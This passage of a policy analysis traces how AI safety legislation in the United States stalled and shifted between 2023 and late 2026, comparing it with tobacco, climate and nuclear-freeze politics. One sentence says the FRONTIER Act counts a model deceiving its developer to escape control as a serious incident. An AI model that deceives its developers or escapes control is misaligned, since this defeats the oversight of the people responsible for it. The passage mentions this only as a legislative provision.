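In Krehbiel's theory, the votes that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. The 2022 law lacked that protection because it passed with just 50 senators and the vice-president's casting vote, and three years later the other party could also muster those votes.

### How climate change became a party issue

In 1997 senators of both parties voted together, for various reasons. The gap between Democratic and Republican voters over the threat of climate change was about 25 percentage points in 2001, and Legal Planet reports that it had doubled by 2010.

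Some historians blame manufactured doubt. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces how a few scientists disputed the evidence on tobacco and later on climate. One of them, the physicist Frederick Seitz, sat on the committee that warned Johnson in 1965, later advised a tobacco company on the medical research it funded, and campaigned against climate treaties in the 1990s. Another, Fred Singer, had challenged the evidence on second-hand smoke. During the 1997 debate, Hagel added to the Senate's official record a newspaper article in which Singer called global warming "mostly a phantom problem".

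*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that many Republicans became sceptical about climate change in reaction to Democrats. The researchers combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by year from 1986 and by quarter from 2001 to 2014, and used software to find party leaders' cues in news coverage. Scepticism moved with those cues, especially the ones from Democrats, including among Republicans. An experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online further supported the idea that the cues were a cause. An article from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, concludes that organised denial gets too much of the blame, because Republicans mostly heard about the danger from politicians they already opposed.

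A comparison with evolution also suggests that leaders influence public doubts about climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much news American conservatives followed was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change but did not predict their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, how much political news they followed should have mattered equally little in both cases.

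Backlash and manufactured doubt probably reinforced each other. A Republican who disliked Al Gore still needed a reason to think Gore was wrong, and Singer supplied one. The effects of backlash and doubt are hard to separate in polls, because Democrats tended to speak most when a bill was advancing, which is also when its opponents spent most. But the evidence of backlash gives more reason to worry that Republican voters will reject AI regulation if they hear the case for it mostly from the left.

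### A million people and a resolution

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each side able to check that the other had stopped. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to support a freeze, probably the largest American demonstration until then. Voters backed the freeze that year in nine of the ten states that held ballots on it, and in dozens of cities and counties. In most polls, about 70% of Americans were in favour.

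The freeze therefore had common knowledge and salience, and it soon had a place on the agenda. A freeze resolution lost in the House by two votes in August 1982. Democrats gained 26 seats that November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a new version by 278 votes to 149. It asked the president to negotiate a freeze but did not oblige him to get one. Members had amended it so that a freeze would lapse if cuts in weapons didn't follow in time. Later that month the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for a new missile, the MX. In October the Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40.

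Those who say the nuclear freeze movement failed can point out that American missiles began arriving in Western Europe in November 1983, and that the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons. They can also point to the 1984 election, in which President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

Others think the movement pushed Reagan towards arms control. His administration had been in no hurry to discuss long-range missiles with Moscow, and some of its officials had talked about surviving a nuclear war. In April 1982, as the campaign grew, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed talks on deep cuts, and the talks opened at the end of June. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, told the historian Lawrence Wittner that the White House had seen the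 freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who compared several periods of the Cold War, also concluded that protest had helped bring about arms talks.

In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This was more than the campaigners had asked for on those weapons. But the evidence that the movement caused the treaty is much weaker than the evidence that it hastened the talks. By 1987 the mass protests had ended, and Gorbachev had accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders refused. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons long before the first freeze ballot.

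The last step, from a coalition to a law, failed. Even if all 278 members had supported a binding version, they would have been seven votes short of the two-thirds needed that day to override a veto by Reagan. An act of Congress also could not have bound the Soviet Union.

### Which obstacles AI shares

| Obstacle | Tobacco | Climate change | Nuclear freeze | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
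| Many people would pay for the rules | Smokers and farmers as well as companies | Anyone who buys fuel or electricity | Mostly arms makers and their workers | Few for safety testing, far more for a halt |
| Organised losers | Yes, and united until about 2000 | Yes, including some unions | Yes, with the military | Yes, but AI companies disagree |
| Party division | Slight, with region mattering more | Slight in 1997, deep by 2010 | Moderate | Growing in Congress, unclear among voters |
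| No agreed text | For most of the period | In the Senate | A shared demand, but no binding text | Yes |
| President opposed | At times | At times | Yes | Probably, if the rules are strict |

Drug companies and carmakers also fought hard against regulation but lost within a few years, so organised opposition alone can't explain why these cases were slow. Those industries could adapt to the new rules, whereas nobody could make a safe cigarette and coal mines had only coal to sell. Like coal mines, some AI companies could not adapt to a ban on superintelligence, though they could adapt to compulsory testing.

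The comparison with 2009 should worry supporters of an AI law most. Democrats then had a president who wanted a climate bill and, for several months, 60 seats in the Senate. In the new Congress they will have neither advantage, and they have not agreed on an AI bill.

The AI industry is already divided, and its leaders gave money to both rival networks in the 2026 midterms. The tobacco law passed after Philip Morris changed sides, and the ozone treaty followed a similar change by American producers of CFCs. A company may support regulation for its own advantage, as Philip Morris's rivals suspected, but its support still makes it harder for opponents to say the whole industry objects.

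Doubt about the dangers of AI also differs from doubt about those of tobacco. Heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, whereas tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous. Many researchers and officials who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe have no stake in the matter, and they are disputing a forecast rather than decades of medical records. To show that a company was manufacturing doubt about AI, critics would need documents in which its own experts accepted a danger that it publicly denied, like those that eventually came out about tobacco.

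### Did symbolic votes release the pressure?

Edelman's point about laws that mainly reassure the public could also apply to resolutions, and the freeze resolution looks like an example. If 278 members of the House voted for a freeze and 239 voted for the MX missile the same month, at least 82 of the 435 members must have voted for both. They could tell worried voters about the first vote and defence contractors about the second. The political scientist David Meyer argued in 1990 that sympathetic politicians had weakened the freeze movement by taking up a softened version of its demand.

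The extra pressure would probably have achieved little, though. The president was opposed, the Senate was well short of a majority, and the members who voted both ways would presumably have opposed anything binding. The movement may also have faded because Reagan had opened talks, which was part of what its supporters wanted. And symbolic steps can be followed by further action, as the 1985 convention on the ozone layer was.

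The Byrd-Hagel resolution was also symbolic, but it had a large effect in the other direction. Both senators who wanted a stronger treaty and senators who wanted none voted for it, and opponents of climate policy have cited the 95 votes ever since. A legislator who is worried about AI and signs a vague text about it takes a similar risk, because others can cite the signature in support of positions the legislator doesn't hold.

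The 1965 cigarette law did the most damage because its binding clauses stopped the Federal Trade Commission and the states from acting, which protected the companies from stronger rules that were about to take effect. Few people could have foreseen its other harm, which came in 2000, when the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim to authority over tobacco. The majority treated the six modest tobacco laws that Congress had passed since 1965, none of which gave the agency that power, as evidence that Congress wanted nothing stronger.

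The 1965 law's ban on warnings in cigarette adverts expired in mid-1969, and the Federal Trade Commission was ready to require them. The companies needed Congress to act again, which gave the law's critics something to bargain with. Congress then banned cigarette adverts on television and radio from January 1971. But the companies also gained from this second round, because Congress barred the states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no end date. Like the 1965 ban on warnings, the override of state laws in the draft AI bill of June 2026 would be temporary, lasting three years.

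## AI risk in American politics from 2023 to 2026

Congress spent three years discussing AI without passing safety rules for the most powerful models. In that time three states passed their own, and the Senate voted almost unanimously not to block state AI laws. By early December 2026 the White House had given AI companies a deadline for hiring safety auditors, less than three months after President Trump called the issue a "hoax".

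### A show of hands

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine private "AI Insight Forums". More than 60 senators came to hear the heads of the largest technology companies. The organisers kept reporters out, and senators had to put their questions in writing. Schumer told the press afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. A forum in December dealt with doomsday scenarios.

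Everyone in the room could see that the others agreed, but they had agreed to so little that an executive who wanted one light national standard and a campaigner who wanted strict licensing could both raise their hands. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and left committees to write the rules. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, got a bill on AI accountability through committee, but the full Senate never voted on it.

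Enthusiasm for regulation soon faded. In 2023 OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his administration later opposed state attempts to regulate advanced AI.

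### California asks for less

California's legislature went further than Congress. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to plan against catastrophic misuse, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if their failures led to serious harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

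Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts for advice. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. It does not require outside audits.

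Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted a law on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

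Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law because it required less than his first. Krehbiel's theory would predict this, since the bill had to be acceptable to the governor who had vetoed the first. How much the weaker law achieves depends partly on how officials implement it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's implementation choices will influence AI policy across the United States and abroad.

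### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban was one clause in a huge tax and spending bill, later the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House approved by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had.

In the Senate, the clause risked breaking the strict limits on what budget bills can contain. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, got around this by requiring states to comply with the ban if they wanted broadband money. In late June Cruz agreed on a softer version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which would have lasted five years and exempted laws protecting children and musicians. Child-safety groups objected,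 and Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day, then moved to delete the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the ban. Cruz voted to delete his own clause. Like the unanimous Senate vote on drug safety in 1962, this result exaggerates how many senators agreed, because some who had supported the ban saw no point in voting for it once it was going to fail.

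Even so, two years after the first forum, a coalition had formed to block a measure, but none had formed to pass one. Suppose 30 senators oppose a ban on state AI laws because they fear an AI catastrophe, 15 because they want states to protect children online, and 10 because they dislike Washington telling states what to do. All 55 can vote to delete the ban. If a federal testing bill then comes up, the 30 may support it, but the 15 will ask what it does for children and the 10 will probably vote no.

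The rules helped too, because deleting the clause took a simple majority and no drafting, whereas a safety law would normally need 60 votes and an agreed text. The ban would also have taken away powers that state officials already had, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it.

Senators had voted to keep Congress from overriding state AI laws, but they had done nothing to limit what the president could try. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

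### A model the public couldn't use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and restricted access to it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the AI debate changed remarkably after that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials. These officials had dismissed worries about AI and national security for months, and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to override state laws.

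A company that holds back a product gives up sales, so its warning is harder to dismiss than a signature on a statement. Anthropic could still benefit from seeming to have built something too powerful to release, and some officials abroad suspected hype. But officials with access could test Mythos on real software, whereas they couldn't test a forecast about superintelligence.

In May, 35 members of Congress signed a joint letter on AI. They made up less than 7% of Congress, but each could see who else was willing to be named. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft bill, the Great American AI Act, followed in June and was more important. Roll Call reported that the bill would for three years override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on how people use one.

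Bullock called the draft the best federal plan for advanced AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law. Preemption attracted Republicans and companies to the draft but drove away people who agreed with most of the rest.

The sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license outside bodies to check developers' work and have 180 days to write the main rules. The bill also broadened the definition of a serious incident to include cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted that the June draft, unlike the state laws, left out such cases.

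On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to the OpenAI hack. Under the bill, the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a model after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). By the end of July, the House had two bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, but neither had reached a vote by September.

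### Sanders, then Coxon

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements to stop superintelligence in other countries.

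Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* identified Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some members of Congress reacted at once, although Congress was away from Washington. Klobuchar said it was clear that Congress needed to "act now and not wait". Cruz wrote that he was working with Klobuchar and Thune, by then the majority leader, on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, published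 a five-step plan that included certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now".

Coxon's warning was unusual because it described what other people privately believed, rather than reporting a new experiment or accident. Outsiders had long wondered whether AI researchers who talked about extinction meant it, and Coxon, who had just given up a job at Anthropic, told everyone at once that they did. The source also mattered, as it had with the moderates who marched in Leipzig, because Anthropic's staff have more reason than Sanders to defend the company.

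Coxon deserves only part of the credit. The hacking incidents of the summer were still in the news, heads of some of the largest AI companies also called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had begun their talks before any of this, and the resignation drew attention to them.

Not everyone accepted that the warnings called for a new law. Trump wrote on 14 September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published the next day in a left-wing American magazine, similarly argued for using existing laws instead of panicking, and suggested that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason for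 talk of slowing down.

They had a point about existing law, since a company whose model hacks another company may already be liable. But such laws mostly apply after the damage, and they don't clearly give any agency the right to test a model before its release, which was the power that senators were debating.

### What the Senate negotiators had on the table

The bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing had no published text, so its contents are known only from aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported four main parts.

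- Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" meant, or at least no reporter could find out.
- The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a developer was meeting this duty, and could send government auditors to test its products.
- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
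- States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

A power to block models was a large step for a Republican majority leader to consider. Only 14 months earlier, Cruz had tried to stop states from enforcing far milder rules. Cruz wanted both the court review and the limits on state laws, while Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test models. Such a deal could have attracted votes from both parties.

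The same terms also lost it support. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks and publicly raised concerns about them the day after Coxon resigned. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Conservatives had the opposite complaint about Democratic plans. Cantwell later published six principles for regulating AI, including mandatory standards and continuous independent testing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), a reply written for the Cato Institute, argued that a federal law would do good only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

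OpenAI was the most supportive company in the talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Its position fits Yandle's account of bootleggers, because the draft would have freed it from some state laws. But OpenAI had also asked for federal licensing in 2023, when no state had a law on advanced AI. The company may have sincerely wanted federal rules and still preferred this version because it was cheaper.

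### Three weeks from alarm to standstill

Senators returned to Washington on 14 September with several rival plans. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI models for risks including loss of control. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill requiring companies to build a kill switch that they, not the government, would control. He thought passing anything bigger was impossible before the elections and unlikely soon after, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

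Republican leaders gave the Senate negotiators little help. House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. He also said America could not have "a moratorium on the development of AI" because it would lose its edge to China. Sanders had proposed a moratorium, as had, in a looser sense, the company leaders who wanted to slow down, but the Senate negotiators had not. A moratorium was the boldest proposal, and it was easier for opponents to attack than the negotiators' proposal, which was the closest to passing.

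John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he didn't see a solution that would get a vote, given the short time and other priorities. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that on 15 September several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its weekly policy lunch, a week after the warning that had supposedly alarmed Congress. Tillis publicly rejected the president's "hoax" description, but thought regulation should start with the industry.

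By 29 September the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the committee would not act before the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), he had already cancelled one markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

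Nobody has given a full account of why the talks stalled. Negotiators hadn't settled preemption or who would test models, and they had little time left. Trump had also suggested that he wouldn't sign a new law, so Republicans risked annoying him by passing a bill he might veto. Democrats who expected to gain seats in November may have seen less reason to accept Cruz's terms in September. A deal could have failed for all of these reasons.

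### An objection and a lunch

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to immediately pass a much simpler bill. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards under the bill. Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report a safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

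Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that a federal standard also had to deal with state laws.

One objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted no. Warner's bill didn't have a number yet, and he can hardly have expected it to pass. But the request made Cruz explain his opposition in public, and the exchange showed how much the two agreed on. Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on his own bill. They disagreed about who should decide that a model is unsafe, and about the states.

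Trump and Johnson were having lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. When a reporter asked why the companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the president and the executives had signed. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, listed some steps, and said it might make sense to turn these into law "over time".

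Johnson had already shown how the accord could take the place of a bill. Outside the White House, he praised the industry's principles and its promise of "internal and external review", but committed the House only to further deliberation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their shareholders.

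Voluntary commitments depend heavily on publicity, because embarrassment is the main penalty for breaking them and legislators can't hold companies to terms they haven't seen. The joint commitment was public, but the administration also had an unpublished AI framework. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still asking about it a week later.

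### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Frustration with Trump explains the result better than AI does, and very few voters had named AI as the country's main problem in September. Sanders, however, told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide, according to Newsweek. AI policy may still change because of an election that was mostly about other issues, as family leave policy did after 1992.

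Democrats had 47 senators during the September talks, so a bill that all of them supported needed 13 Republicans to end a filibuster and 20 to override a veto. From January, such a bill will need only four and 11.

Cruz will also lose the power to schedule the Commerce Committee's markups. That power will most likely go to Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who has resisted the override of state laws that Cruz insisted on.

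By 7 November incoming Democrats were already preparing a batch of AI bills, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). On 19 November Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, bring in outside reviewers, fine companies that broke the rules, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. In a joint announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

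Two weeks later the sponsors had a full discussion draft, Senator Adam Schiff of California had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI and MONITOR bills the strongest and most comprehensive so far. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR has the strictest rules on releasing models, and FRONTIER is the least prescriptive.

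| Proposal in 2026 | Who was behind it | Main check on dangerous models | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Outside bodies with a federal licence | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| Senate draft, September | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Government auditors, and a power to block models, subject to the courts | Stops states enforcing laws on certain risks |
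| SAFE AI Act, November and December | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Outside reviewers, and emergency power to stop a model | States can go further |
| MONITOR Act, December | Schiff (D) | Government approval before any release | States can go further |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December | Trahan (D) | Government evaluations, and a power to block models | States can go further |

The biggest change, shown in the last column, was in whether bills would override state laws. In June and September, negotiators offered to override them to win Republican votes. After the election, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws, and a Republican sponsor of one saw this as an advantage.

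But Maloy is one member of the House, and Trump and Cruz both want a single national rule. Four Republican senators could ask for preemption again in exchange for their votes to end a filibuster, and the president could ask for it before signing a bill. The December bills may therefore be a starting point for negotiation. This Congress ends in a few weeks, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in January.

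### Where the chain broke

In September 2026, members of both parties quickly began to voice in public the worries they had held in private. Something close to common knowledge followed, at least in the Senate. Warner said on the floor that everyone thought Congress needed to act, and the man blocking the bill shared much of the worry. AI had also reached the agenda, because the majority leader himself was negotiating a bill, whereas in 2023 senators had only listened.

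The coalition then failed to form. Trump's veto threat was only part of the reason. It made every other problem worse, but the negotiators hadn't agreed on a text that he could veto. Senators who wanted action were split among at least five plans, and the disputes over state laws and testing predated Trump's remarks that month. Because public salience was low, legislators who left Washington without a law had little reason to expect voters to punish them.

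Unlike Congress, some states have regulated AI risk, and Congress could copy their approach. California dropped the clauses that had drawn the veto and kept the reporting duties. A federal law limited to published safety plans and incident reports might get 60 votes in the Senate fairly easily. Many of those who fear a catastrophe would consider it too weak, as would some moderates after the hacking incidents.

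### Did the White House replace a law or prepare one?

Federal action in the autumn came mostly from the executive branch. October's guidance on incidents was voluntary, but by early December the White House's SI Force had told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively formalizing the administration's current approach. The administration had objected to new rules, but in practice it was already involved in deciding which models companies could release.

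In September executive action looked like a replacement for legislation. Johnson cited the companies' promises instead of a bill, and the president said his existing powers were enough. Executive action may have the same effect in 2027. Like a weak first law, the president's orders would give senators something to compare a stricter bill with, which would lower the limit on how strict a bill could be and still pass over his veto.

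Executive action can also make a law easier to write. Once companies have hired auditors, legislators can see what audits cost and what auditors find, and the companies can no longer call audits unworkable. A company that already pays for an audit has a reason to want its competitors to pay for one, much as American producers of CFCs wanted limits on their European rivals.

The evidence up to December fits both accounts but increasingly favours preparation. In about two months, the White House moved from a promise that each company would look after its own safety to a demand for outside auditors by a set deadline, and the new bills include similar outside reviews. It isn't yet clear how independent the auditors will be, or what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

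Executive rules are also easy to cancel. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and companies no longer had to give the government their test results from the day Trump revoked it. Trump or the president who takes office in January 2029 could drop the auditors just as quickly.
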